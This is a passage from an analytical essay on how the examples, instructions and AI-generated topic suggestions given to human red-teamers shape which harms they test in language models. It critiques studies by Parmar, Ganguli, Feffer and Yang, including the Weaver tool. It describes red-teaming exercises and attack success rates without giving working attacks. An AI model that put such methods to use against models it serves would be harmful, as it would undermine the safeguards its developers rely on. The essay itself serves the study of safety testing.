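
Some evidence suggests that language models can also widen a search. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an undergraduate design course in which language models helped groups produce more ideas and consider a broader range of solutions. In another 2024 study, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas and developed them further. The second result is less relevant to coverage, because a person can produce many detailed ideas on one subject.

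*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) challenges the claim that better individual work must come with more sameness. The researchers found that varying the characters the AI adopted when it helped people could reduce the convergence Doshi and Hauser had reported. They acknowledge that the method takes more computing power and still needs testing with other models, languages and groups of people.

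An experiment with images gives partial support. In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which simulated people with different life stories each produce a design. These designs were more varied than those from a generic assistant, but less varied than designs based on real people's preferences. Sixteen creative professionals tried the tool, and their accounts suggest that it helped them find unexpected directions and overcome fixation. The study measured the variety of the tool's suggestions, but not whether the professionals' own work became more varied as a result.

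Taken together, these studies make sameness look like a common result of ordinary AI assistance and one that better design can reduce.

### When examples help

Memory research also shows that hints can help. Bäuml notes that people who have learned words from several categories usually recall more of them if they then see the names of all the categories. If they see only half the names, they recall fewer words from the unnamed categories. This suggests that organisers can fairly safely give red-teamers a short list of broad headings if it covers the whole range of risks. A list that covers only half the range is more dangerous, and nobody has a complete one.

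One word from each category typically improves recall, but several from each can undo the benefit. Clara's list has five kinds of fraud and five kinds of malicious code. On this evidence, ten topics from ten different areas would help her more, since each could remind her of an area without crowding out her own ideas within it.

The number of examples seems to matter less than one might expect. Pepe and colleagues found no significant link between the number of hints and the size of the impairment, which has appeared with as few as four hints and as many as 42. Some individual experiments found that more hints caused more impairment, especially when the hints were strongly associated with one another. Cutting Clara's list from ten topics to five might therefore help little if all five were kinds of fraud.

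Distant examples may inspire people while giving them less to copy. In some of the experiments on general knowledge, hints hindered recall only if they came from the same category as the answers. Designers have long used analogies from other fields for a similar reason. Inkspire, a tool built by Lin and colleagues, turns an abstract request such as a "protective" car into an analogy such as a tortoise, and shows AI designs as rough sketches. Users said it inspired them more and helped them explore more than a standard image generator did. But the tool differed from the generator in several ways and users rated their own experience, so we can't tell from the study how much the analogies contributed.

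The sketches are rough because design research has also found that polished images cause more fixation than rough ones. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues list other conditions that affect how strongly people fixate on examples, including the examples' quality, their novelty and when people see them. If the finding about polish extends to text, a bare topic such as "tenancy law" should narrow a tester's search less than a complete example of a successful attack.

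Examples can also raise quality while reducing originality. De Freitas and colleagues describe this trade-off in design contests, where average quality is higher but originality is lower when contestants can see the leading entries. A red-teaming organiser who shows testers the best attacks so far might likewise get a higher attack success rate but narrower coverage.

### How testing differs from design and story writing

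Originality matters less in red-teaming than in product development. A company looking for a new product may need only one exceptional idea, while a red team needs to find as many serious failures as it can, including the obvious ones. If the model does write malicious code, Clara should test for that whether or not the idea is original, and it would be odd to count her use of the suggestion as a failure of creativity.

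Repetition is also less wasteful in testing than in a collection of stories, because several versions of the same failure can help developers understand it.

*Idea fixation in design* notes that the early fixation experiments mainly used pictures as examples. A designer can copy parts of a pictured bicycle rack without noticing. A topic name has hardly any parts to copy, so testers given one may fixate less on visible features. They could still fixate on the general subject, which counting copied parts would not detect.

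Testers also get an immediate response to each idea, unlike people sketching avatars in a 20-minute drawing task. If Clara tries three kinds of fraud and the model refuses every time, she has a reason to abandon the list, but if the first attempt succeeds, she has a reason to stay with it, as participants in the study by Kim and colleagues did with tactics that worked. The effect of a suggestion may therefore depend on whether the model fails on it early.

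Finally, many red-teaming exercises last much longer than these experiments. A tester with two weeks can finish the list, forget it and return to her own ideas. If she has only half an hour, she may not get past the fifth topic, even if the list has no effect on her memory or imagination.

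## How organisers' examples and instructions shape what gets tested

A list of suggestions can narrow people's search even if no AI wrote it. Organisers have long given crowdworkers instructions with a few examples, and crowdworkers have tended to write similar ones.

The broadest evidence comes from datasets that test how well computers understand language. The creators of such a dataset describe the task and write some sample questions, and crowdworkers then write thousands more. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the samples with the crowdworkers' questions in 14 English datasets. They looked for recurring strings of two or more words, merged near-duplicates, and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and about 60% of the crowdworkers' questions.

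One of the datasets included questions about the duration of events. All three sample questions used the words "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions people then wrote, although they could have asked about duration in many other ways.

In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples they were given. Four of those five had ten or more examples, compared with an average of about eight, so giving more examples doesn't seem to prevent copying. Parmar and colleagues suggest using many examples as one way to make instructions more diverse, but their figures give this little support unless the extra examples also differ from one another.

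These percentages can't prove that anyone copied. Several of the dominant patterns were ordinary phrases such as "What is", which begins many English questions. If an organiser chooses typical examples, they will also resemble typical answers, even if they had no influence. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, each matching that dataset's own examples. That makes copying more likely, but removing the examples is a better test.

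### What happens without the examples

Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with or without examples.

| Task | Questions following the dominant pattern, with examples | Without examples | Distinct patterns, with examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| What a word in a passage refers to | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

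The examples made the dominant pattern much more common and roughly halved the number of different patterns. But even without examples, 38% of the questions about duration followed it, so much of the repetition in the real dataset probably came from ordinary English phrasing. The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per version. If that is the number, all ten students completed both versions, and the first could have influenced their responses to the second. The students were also specialists in language technology, who might think about wording differently from crowdworkers.

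A larger experiment found that the kind of example people see matters more than whether they see one. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, asked crowdworkers to rewrite sentences without changing their meaning, then scored how far each rewrite departed from the original wording. Rewrites averaged 68 when workers saw examples that changed both words and sentence structure, 55 when the examples changed only words, and 63 when there were no examples. The difference between 63 and 68 was not significant.

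With the narrow examples, however, 90% of the rewritten sentences kept the original meaning, compared with 74% for the richer examples. An organiser who mainly wants usable answers might therefore choose narrow examples without noticing the loss of variety. Offering a bonus for sentences that nobody else had written raised the variety score only from 68 to 69.

Practitioners seem to recognise the problem. *LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of five specialists, three of whom mentioned that the examples in instructions dictate how diverse the resulting data is. All five said that people mostly look for such bias after collecting the data, when it is harder to correct.

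All this evidence concerns wording. Parmar and colleagues counted matching words, so two questions beginning "how long" would count as the same pattern even if one was about a war and the other about baking a cake. The experiments show that people pick up the form of an example. In red-teaming, form would be closer to tactics than to topics, so the experiments don't show that an example about bank robbery makes testers forget about medical advice.

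Narrow data can also make a system look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, the smaller models scored 24.5% lower on average on questions that didn't follow it. The gap was 8.3% for larger models, and smaller still when the training data included all the questions. These models are obsolete, but red-teaming data carries a similar risk. Ganguli and colleagues used crowdworkers' attacks to train a model that scores how harmless a response is, then used that model to make chatbots safer. If developers test such a chatbot with new attacks written from the same instructions, they may overestimate how safe it is.

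### The examples in red-teaming instructions

Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers four example topics: stereotypes about other cultures, inappropriate remarks in ordinary conversation, help with something illegal, and extremist views. They also asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The two most common subjects of the attacks, discrimination and hate speech, fit these instructions well. The instructions don't mention code, which was missing from the attacks.

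We can't tell whether the instructions caused this pattern, because the study had no group that worked without the examples. Discrimination and hate speech are also obvious things to try, and the workers went well beyond the examples, for instance by trying to extract personal information. At most, we can say that Anthropic's data reflects both the workers' own ideas and those the instructions suggested.

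Other organisers give testers less discretion. Meta's instructions for a 2021 exercise asked people to make a chatbot use offensive language, and defined three kinds: hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues point out that developers used the resulting dataset to train automatic detectors of offensive replies, which were later used in automated red-teaming. These detectors recognise only certain kinds of offensive reply, so the limits of the original exercise carried over to the automated tests.

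Kim and colleagues set the narrowest task, asking for harmful responses about a single stereotype, so the lack of other failures in their results is not evidence that the model avoids them.

### How instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using human testers and 190 automated. They found that instructions vary in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples, and whether they define harm. The others are the expertise required of testers, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of evaluation, the format of reports, the limits on time and other resources, whether testers work at the same time, and what they gain from taking part.

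Instructions to red-teamers range from a single line to several hundred words. Some never explain what counts as harmful, while others list categories with criteria for each. Two teams could therefore test the same model for the same kind of harm under almost entirely different instructions.

Organisers also often choose the subject. Of the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues sorted by target in their review, 21 focused on specific categories of harm and only five were open-ended. Instructions for people tend to be more specific about the subject than instructions for AI agents, perhaps because organisers recruit people for their knowledge of a field. Instructions for people are also more likely to restrict what testers may do, for example by banning destructive actions.

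These findings depend on what organisers choose to reveal. Some publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without saying what they asked testers to do. At in-person events, organisers may also have explained the task in ways that no report records.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises with human testers to see whether such differences matter. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their mental health) and at three levels of detail, from naming only the kind of harm to giving one specific instance. This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions.

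An AI agent wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Technical failures reduced the usable responses to 20,812. A second AI model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 6 or more as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | With | 0.217 |
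| | Without | 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm | With | 0.151 |
| | Without | 0.187 |
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad | 0.183 |
| | Middle | 0.161 |
| | Narrow | 0.173 |
| Length | Short | 0.180 |
| | Medium | 0.149 |
| | Long | 0.192 |

Instructions with examples had a success rate about 1.5 times that of instructions without them. Instructions that defined harm had a lower one than those that didn't, and medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones.

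The averages for each level of detail hide differences between the three kinds of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, the success rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227. But the researchers used only one specific instance for each kind of harm, so the final rise may be due less to detail in general than to the instance they picked, which the models might have handled badly.

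Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced proprietary model, first as an extra target and then as the attacker. The main results pointed in the same direction. But when they analysed the new target on its own, the length of the instructions no longer had a detectable effect. Length had been the strongest predictor in the original analysis, so organisers probably shouldn't shorten or lengthen their instructions based on this study.

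### How much to trust the effect of examples

The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so these comparisons are true experiments. The evidence about examples and definitions is observational, because whether a set of instructions included them depended on which of the five original exercises it came from.

Only two of the five original sets of instructions, those from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, contained examples. These two differ from the other three in many other ways, including tone, rules and the people they addressed. Although there are twenty thousand responses, the comparison is of only two sets of instructions with three. If Anthropic's instructions worked well for some unrelated reason, the examples would appear to be the cause.

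Feffer and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving each original its own baseline success rate in their statistical model. The effects of examples and definitions were still significant in the main experiment. When the more advanced model wrote the attacks, neither effect was significant (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions), but both became highly significant once the researchers removed the separate baselines.

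They justify this by saying that the baselines and the two properties overlap, which makes them hard to estimate together. That is true, but because of this overlap, removing the baselines attributes to the examples the effect of any other difference between the originals. The second result is therefore little further evidence that examples themselves raise the success rate. A better experiment would add examples to instructions that lack them, remove them from those that have them, and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

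Another limitation is that the attackers were AI agents, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies of people. Some of their suggested explanations seem unlikely to apply to human testers. For instance, they think a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal. An AI agent might become more cautious after reading one, but a human tester wouldn't refuse to continue for that reason, and the model under attack never sees the tester's instructions. A definition might even help people by making it clearer what to look for.

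The effect of examples is more plausible in people, because crowdworkers readily copy the form of the samples they see. But people also get bored, compete with one another and take pride in original ideas, so it is hard to guess from an AI agent's behaviour how much examples would influence them overall.

### The harm named and the model tested

Feffer and colleagues also compared how the organiser's choice of which harm to name and which model to test affected the odds of a successful attack (the chance that it succeeds divided by the chance that it fails). A typical change in the named harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31.

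These factors come from the spread between groups. On the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses, success varied between the three kinds of harm with a standard deviation of 0.214, and between the five models with a standard deviation of 0.273. Raising *e* to these powers gives

*e*^0.214 ≈ 1.24 and *e*^0.273 ≈ 1.31

If 17% of attacks succeed, close to the overall average, the odds of success are 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.205. Multiplying those odds by 1.24 raises the success rate to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model.

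That holds for these five models, which all have publicly available weights and were about equally vulnerable. When the researchers added the proprietary model, which was much harder to attack, the standard deviation between models rose from 0.273 to 1.742, a factor of about 5.7, compared with 1.24 for the named harm. The first two numbers are therefore similar more because of which models were selected than because of how much instructions matter. The estimates of spread are also rough, since they come from only three kinds of harm and five or six models.

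Examples, definitions, length and level of detail together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in success. Adding the original exercise, the kind of harm and the model raised this to about 10%.

### More successes can mean less coverage

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many topics they reached. Examples could raise the first number while lowering the second.

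Imagine ten topics within one kind of harm. Attacks succeed 40% of the time on two of them and 8% of the time on the other eight. An agent that spreads its attacks evenly has a success rate of

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8% = 14.4%

which is the rate Feffer and colleagues found without examples. Now suppose that the examples mention the two weak topics, and that the agent sends 43% of its attacks there instead of 20%. The rate becomes

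0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 8% ≈ 21.8%

which is almost exactly the rate they found with examples. No individual attack has become any better. The remaining 57% of attacks could be spread over all eight other topics, or the agent could drop four of those topics entirely, and the success rate would be the same.

The examples might just as well have improved the attacks on every topic without changing which topics were covered, or introduced topics that the agent would otherwise have missed. All these possibilities fit the published success rates, and the true explanation may be a mixture of them. The ten topics are my own invention.

 

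Checking this would not require a new experiment, because Feffer and colleagues kept the attacks and offer to share them with researchers on request. Someone could group the attacks by topic, compare the sets written with and without examples, and check whether they stayed on the subject. Some of the attacks printed in the paper have nothing to do with the harm named in the instructions, so naming a topic doesn't guarantee that anyone tests it.

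### Is coverage "a design decision"?

Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". If an exercise finds few failures of some kind, they say, that result reflects the instructions as well as the model, and no exercise can show that a model is free of harms that organisers never asked testers to look for.

The second point is clearly right, and it doesn't depend on the simulation. An exercise about one stereotype can't show that a model gives safe medical advice. Most of the human exercises in the review targeted specific categories of harm, so their organisers had decided much of what would be tested before testing began.

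The simulation is weaker support. It found that success rates differ between kinds of harm, but this could be because models are better protected against some harms than others. To show that instructions determine coverage, the researchers would have had to measure which topics the attacks reached.

Organisers' instructions shape some exercises more than others. An organiser who restricts testers to a list decides the limits of what they can find, but one who invites them to make up their own topics only makes some topics more likely. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, turned to personal information as a topic without any prompting.

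Open-ended instructions don't always lead to varied testing. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues write that specific instructions can bias testers towards the organiser's priorities, while vague ones can produce results with little relevance to how people use the system. They also found that none of the six exercises they examined had combined a large crowd, open-ended instructions and generous resources. A large crowd with generous resources would have less reason to settle for whatever was quickest to break, so the poor variety of past open-ended exercises may be due as much to haste as to vague instructions.

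### The case for publishing instructions

If instructions affect what testers find, readers need to see them. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it, which is a little too strong. A model that explains how to commit a serious crime is a problem whatever the tester had read. The instructions matter most when testers find little, because a low success rate could mean that the model is safe or that nobody looked in the right place.

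The instructions also matter for the fair comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues call for. Two companies may have given their testers different examples, definitions of harm and topics, and a reader who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell that the comparison is unfair.

Publishing the instructions given to testers also helps later research. Ganguli and colleagues published theirs in 2022, so other researchers could reuse them in an experiment four years later. Ganguli's team had designed its exercise in isolation, and wanted the field to settle together what testers should be told, along with other questions.

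Companies have reasons to keep their red-teaming private. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the results can embarrass an organisation or reveal sensitive information about its system, and detailed instructions could help someone misuse a model. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 review led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and there was no standard for what to disclose. But instructions for human testers often consist largely of goals, topics and rules, which are much less dangerous to publish than a collection of successful attacks.

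When the full text is too risky to publish, Feffer and colleagues propose describing it along their thirteen dimensions. That would help readers judge whether two exercises are comparable, but it could leave out what the examples were about, which matters most for coverage. A list of the suggested topics would be more informative than saying that testers received "some examples" and, in most cases, no more dangerous.

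The 2024 review recommends that reports also name important areas of risk that the team knowingly left untested. Listing them takes little work and would stop readers from assuming that an area is safe because the report doesn't mention it. But the list can't include areas that nobody thought of. To notice that a whole subject is missing, as Ganguli and colleagues did with code, outsiders need both the instructions and the number of tests on each topic.

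## The Weaver experiment on suggested concepts

Yang and colleagues measured which topics people chose, whereas the studies of organisers' examples mostly measured how people worded their answers or how often their attacks worked. In the experiment, the same people tested one model with Weaver's suggestions and another without them. With the suggestions, they named more topics and more varied ones, but at least one topic that was popular among unaided testers seems to have almost disappeared.

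Yang and colleagues designed Weaver to counter local search by laying out the whole area in advance.

### From a seed concept to a tree

The user first types a seed concept, which can be as simple as the name of the task. Weaver then sends a language model a series of requests about that concept. Each request corresponds to a relation in ConceptNet, a public database of how everyday concepts are connected. For the relation "type of", Weaver requests a list of some types of the seed concept. Other requests cover its causes, its consequences, the motives behind it, the places where it appears, and the people or things that oppose it. The paper reports 25 relations, but its appendix lists 26 requests.

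These relations are deliberately general so that the same set can be used for any subject, but some fit certain subjects badly. For example, one relation covers the materials a concept is made of, which makes sense for a bicycle but not for feminism. Users can add their own relations.

The answers form the first layer of a tree. Weaver then makes the same requests about each answer to produce a second layer. A chain of such requests can easily drift off topic, so each request states how its concept relates to the one above it, for example that spreading misinformation is a way of being toxic online. This also helps when a word has several meanings.

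Building the two layers takes about 30 seconds and yields around 500 concepts. The user can open any branch to go deeper, ask for more suggestions at any point, delete concepts or type in new ones.

### How Weaver chooses what to show

Weaver begins with ten suggestions because 500 would be too many to read. It tries to pick concepts that are relevant to the seed but far apart from one another.

To estimate relevance, Weaver takes a sentence stating that the concept often occurs in the context of the seed, and uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to calculate how predictable that sentence is. To estimate distance, it compares the concepts' embeddings, which come from a model called SentenceBERT. The best set of *k* concepts is the one with the highest value of

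(sum of the distances between all pairs in the set) + α × (sum of the relevance scores in the set)

The number α sets how much relevance counts. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten concepts from 100, and checking them all would take far too long, so Weaver uses a shortcut. For each candidate, it adds α times the candidate's relevance to its distances from all the other candidates, then drops the candidate with the lowest total. It recalculates the totals and repeats until only *k* candidates remain.

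Suppose the seed is "feminism", α is 1, and Weaver has to keep two of four candidates: "equal wages" (A), "equal pay" (B), "voting rights" (C) and "bicycles" (D). A and B are only 0.1 apart. C is 0.8 from both, and D is 0.9 from everything.

| Candidate | Relevance | Distances to the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 | 3.1 |
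| D | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 | 2.8 |

A goes first. It is the second most relevant candidate, but it nearly duplicates B. Without A, the totals become

B: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6

C: 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3

D: 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9

so D goes next, because it is irrelevant. B and C remain, with a combined value of 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.3. In this case the shortcut finds the best of the six possible pairs, which it doesn't always do.

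In the first round, "bicycles" had a higher total than either "equal wages" or "equal pay" only because it was far from everything else. This tendency grows with the number of candidates, because each total contains one relevance score but a distance to every other candidate. With 100 candidates, there are 99 distances. Unless α is large, an odd concept can stay in for many rounds while sensible ones drop out because they resemble their neighbours. Yang and colleagues specify only that α is positive.

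A topic can therefore be missing from the first ten suggestions either because the language model never listed it or because Weaver dropped it for being too similar to another topic.

### What the testers did

The participants were 20 graduate students, most of whom had worked on machine learning for more than three years. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on stance detection, which means labelling a sentence as in favour of something, against it or neither. The sentences were about feminism in one half of the session and combating climate change in the other. A test failed if the participant thought the label was wrong. Wrong labels are ordinary mistakes rather than dangerous behaviour, but testers still have to decide what to test.

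Each half lasted 30 minutes. In one, participants had Weaver's suggested concepts, and in the other they typed in every concept themselves. The researchers varied which condition came first and which subject went with each, so that practice or an easier subject wouldn't favour either condition. Both conditions included AdaTest, a tool that suggests individual test sentences, so participants always had some help from AI and the conditions differed only in whether Weaver suggested concepts.

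Participants wrote and ran tests for the first 25 minutes, then had five minutes to select or create concepts worth testing later. Yang and colleagues added this second stage because a pilot study had shown that writing tests takes much longer than thinking of concepts, and they wanted to approximate what people would do in a longer session.

With Weaver, participants identified 57.6% more concepts, and those concepts fell into 47.7% more clusters. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). By a standard measure of effect size, Weaver accounted for about 31% of the variation in the number of concepts and 41% in the number of clusters. The subject and the order of the conditions made almost no difference to the number of concepts.

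These effects are large for such a small study. But because of the five-minute stage, the counts include concepts that participants only marked for later, so they show what participants thought was worth testing rather than what they had tested.

### Why failures did not increase

Participants found about 11 failing tests in each condition, or 0.44 a minute. This is not very surprising, since writing tests took most of the time and Weaver doesn't speed that up. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions people without Weaver would run out of concepts and fall behind. That is plausible, but the experiment was too short to show it.

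Coverage could also have differed even with the same number of failures, since the study did not count how many topics the failures fell under. Most participants (80%) agreed that Weaver helped them test the model more holistically, but they may have felt more thorough than they were.

Yang and colleagues also tried Weaver with two practitioners who were building real products, spending about three hours with each. One was developing a system that turns transcripts into instructions. After exploring Weaver's concepts, this practitioner noticed that the instructions always followed the order of the transcript, even where the speaker had taken a detour and the steps needed rearranging. The practitioner had already been working on the system for a while without noticing this. However, the researchers were on hand to help, and they did not compare the sessions with three hours of unaided testing.

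The other practitioner was building a tool to explain unfamiliar code. Weaver gave generic suggestions for early seeds such as "challenges for summarizing a code script". Its suggestions became useful only after the practitioner worked out that the tool was mainly for novices and mainly for code that draws charts, and put both facts into the seed. Choosing a good seed was helpful in itself, since it made the practitioner state the product's goal explicitly for the first time. But the seed also brings testers' assumptions into the suggestions from the start. If this practitioner was wrong about who would use the tool, the more specific seed would make Weaver less likely to reveal the mistake.

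### How the researchers counted clusters

To measure how varied the concepts were, Yang and colleagues pooled all the concepts the 20 participants had selected or created, then clustered them by their embeddings with a distance threshold of 0.7. This gave 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change, with an average of 6.1 concepts in each. A participant's score was the number of clusters that contained at least one of their concepts. The researchers left out suggestions that nobody had chosen, because including them would have let Weaver's tree influence the clusters.

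Under this scoring, a participant who names "rising sea level" and then a close variant of it adds a concept but no new cluster. Participants without Weaver did this more and more as the session went on, because they found it increasingly hard to think of new areas and refined the concepts they already had. Participants with Weaver kept reaching new clusters, and the gap between the conditions widened as participants named more concepts.

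Some revisiting is inevitable. If someone picked 20 concepts completely at random from 41 equally common clusters, they would reach only about

41 × (1 − (40/41)^20) ≈ 16

of them. A slowdown is therefore not enough to show that people were searching locally. The widening gap is better evidence, because both groups faced the same clusters.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues used SentenceBERT to decide which concepts were far enough apart to count separately, and Weaver uses the same model to choose suggestions that are far apart. A participant who accepted Weaver's first suggestions without thinking would probably have scored well. The improvement may still be real, but it would be more convincing if people who didn't know which condition each concept came from had sorted the concepts by hand. Weaver's users also contributed more concepts to the pool, so the areas Weaver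 favours may have been divided into more clusters.

The scores also describe the average tester rather than the group. The paper doesn't report how many clusters Weaver's users reached together, but its other figures allow a rough check on how much they repeated one another. The two subjects have 87 clusters with an average of 6.1 concepts each, or about 530 concepts. Unaided participants supplied 330 of these, so Weaver's users added about 200. But if Weaver's users named 57.6% more concepts than unaided participants, they must have named at least 520, so roughly 300 of their choices repeated something that someone else had named.

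That figure depends on how the researchers treated similar wordings. It could mean that Weaver's users chose the same suggestions as each other, in which case the group gained less than the average tester did. It could also mean that they named many of the concepts unaided participants had thought of, in which case little was lost. Both probably happened to some extent.

### What the 91% recall figure means

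A list of suggestions is less likely to crowd out testers' own ideas if it already contains them. Yang and colleagues checked the coverage of Weaver's suggestions by measuring recall, the share of concepts on a reference list that also appear in Weaver's tree. They measured it for the two subjects in the experiment and for two tasks involving images, detecting hateful memes and detecting pedestrians. They also judged whether 50 links from each tree made sense.

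| Task | Concepts on the reference list | Share found in Weaver's tree | Share of sampled links that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 101 | 93.1% | 88% |
| Pedestrians | 146 | 91.8% | 74% |
| Feminism | 145 | 86.9% | 84% |
| Climate change | 185 | 91.4% | 76% |

Overall, the trees contained 91% of the reference concepts. A concept counted as found if the tree had it word for word, or if a researcher judged that it matched one of the ten most similar concepts there. Two researchers who labelled the same 50 concepts agreed fairly well (κ = 0.69).

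Most of the missing concepts were either very specific, such as "old photo" where the tree had only "photo", or a combination of two ideas, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. Testers could reach the specific concepts by opening more branches, and the combined ones by putting two suggestions together themselves.

The reference lists for memes and pedestrians came from earlier research. Those for feminism and climate change consisted of the concepts that participants had named without Weaver. Each person tested only one of these two subjects unaided, so each of these two lists came from about ten people, all graduate students with technical backgrounds.

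For those two subjects, recall measures how well Weaver reproduces the topics people already think of, but the tool is meant to suggest topics they miss. Suppose ChatGPT also mislabelled sentences on 20 topics that none of the ten people had thought of. Weaver's recall for feminism would be 86.9% whether its tree contained all 20 or none of them. A better reference for this purpose would list topics on which the model is known to fail, however people had found them.

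The figure is more useful as evidence about displacement. Nearly nine in ten of unaided testers' ideas about feminism were somewhere in the tree. But the tree has about 500 concepts and the first screen has ten, so most of those ideas were hidden until someone opened the right branch.

### Violence and STEM

Yang and colleagues looked at which clusters participants reached for feminism and found that the suggestions changed people's choices as well as adding to them. Participants with Weaver explored violence much more than those without it, but rarely explored concepts like STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which the unaided group chose more often. The researchers suggest this was "possibly because they were too heavily anchored by the suggested concepts".

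This looks like displacement, and is the most direct evidence of it in any test of an AI model discussed so far. But the evidence is thin. The paper shows the pattern in a chart, for feminism only, and gives two examples. The appendix gives statistical results for the number of concepts and clusters, but not how many people explored each cluster, and the researchers didn't test whether the shift was larger than chance would produce. "Possibly" is the right word, because at least three other explanations fit.

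One explanation is that participants had limited time. Anyone who spends five minutes on violence has five fewer for STEM, even if they remember STEM. Choosing a suggestion also takes only a click, while adding a concept means typing it in, so someone in a hurry has a good reason to pick from the list. In that case the list would have made some concepts easier to add without limiting what participants could think of. The weakness of this explanation is that Weaver's users named far more concepts than unaided participants did in the same time, so they had time to add STEM, which takes only a second to type.

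Another possibility is that Weaver never suggested STEM. The recall score of the feminism tree implies that it lacked about 19 of the 145 concepts that unaided participants had named, and STEM could have been one of them. STEM could also have been in the tree's second layer, or a similar concept such as education could have replaced it, as "equal pay" replaced "equal wages".

But STEM's absence from the list can't be the whole explanation, because unaided participants saw no suggested concepts and still thought of it. Its absence would explain why Weaver's users didn't choose STEM more often than unaided participants, but not why they chose it less. Something else, such as lack of time or anchoring, must have held them back. If STEM was on the screen and people passed it over, anchoring is hard to blame, since they would have been ignoring a suggestion. They may just have thought that other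 topics mattered more. A record of what each participant saw would help distinguish these cases.

The pattern could also be partly luck. Each participant tested feminism only once, so the ten or so people who tested it with Weaver were different people from those who tested it without. With 41 clusters, some are also bound to show a gap by chance.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how large a gap luck could produce. Each condition has ten testers, and an unaided tester has a 30% chance of reaching any given cluster. Weaver raises that chance to 44%, matching the average increase in the experiment. It helps equally with every cluster, so it doesn't displace any of them.

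| Unaided testers' lead in a cluster | Chance of this in a given cluster | Chance of this in at least one of 41 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more people | 3.4% | 76% |
| 4 or more people | 1.1% | 36% |
| 5 or more people | 0.3% | 11% |

The 30% is a guess, and the calculation wrongly treats clusters as independent and equally popular, but it shows why the missing counts matter. If four unaided participants and only one Weaver user explored STEM, the difference means very little, but eight against one would be hard to attribute to chance. A surplus of Weaver users in some cluster, such as the surplus in violence, is even easier to get by chance because they reached more clusters on average.

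The results could also depend on the participants' background. Graduate students who work on machine learning have probably discussed women's place in science and technology more than most people have. Their interest in STEM without Weaver may itself have been a bias of the kind that Weaver was meant to correct. Nurses or lawyers might have favoured a different topic without Weaver and dropped that one when using it.

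The loss may not have done any harm. If ChatGPT handled sentences about STEM well, testers lost nothing by neglecting them. Weaver's users may also have covered the topic as a group, even if they rarely tested it.

The experiment makes it quite likely that suggested concepts change which topics people choose, as one would expect. It is much weaker evidence that anchoring is the reason. Convenience explains the rise in violence-related topics just as well, and perhaps some of the fall in STEM topics. An experiment would have to be designed specifically to tell these explanations apart.

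### Newer models and newer studies

The models in the experiment are long out of date. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, which generated Weaver's concepts, in January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo models, the family that participants tested. Nobody can repeat the study exactly, and we can't infer anything about current models from the rate at which people found failures.

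The results about people may last longer, since testers still have limited time and forget things. The method doesn't depend on a particular model either. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt the climate change tree with a downloadable version of Llama 2, recall was 83%, compared with 91% for the original. A current model would probably produce a fuller and more sensible tree. That should leave out fewer topics, but testers might also trust the tree more and add fewer topics of their own, so displacement could get better or worse.

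No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. Yeh, Ren and colleagues (2024) later took a different approach to suggestions in *Exploring Empty Spaces*. Their tool, Amplio, maps an existing set of prompts, shows where there are few or none, and helps the user fill those gaps. Eighteen professional red-teamers used it to add to a set of harmful prompts, and the researchers found that it helped the red-teamers write varied and relevant ones. Amplio starts from the prompts a team already has, whereas Weaver starts from a seed, so its first suggestions don't depend on what the team has tested.

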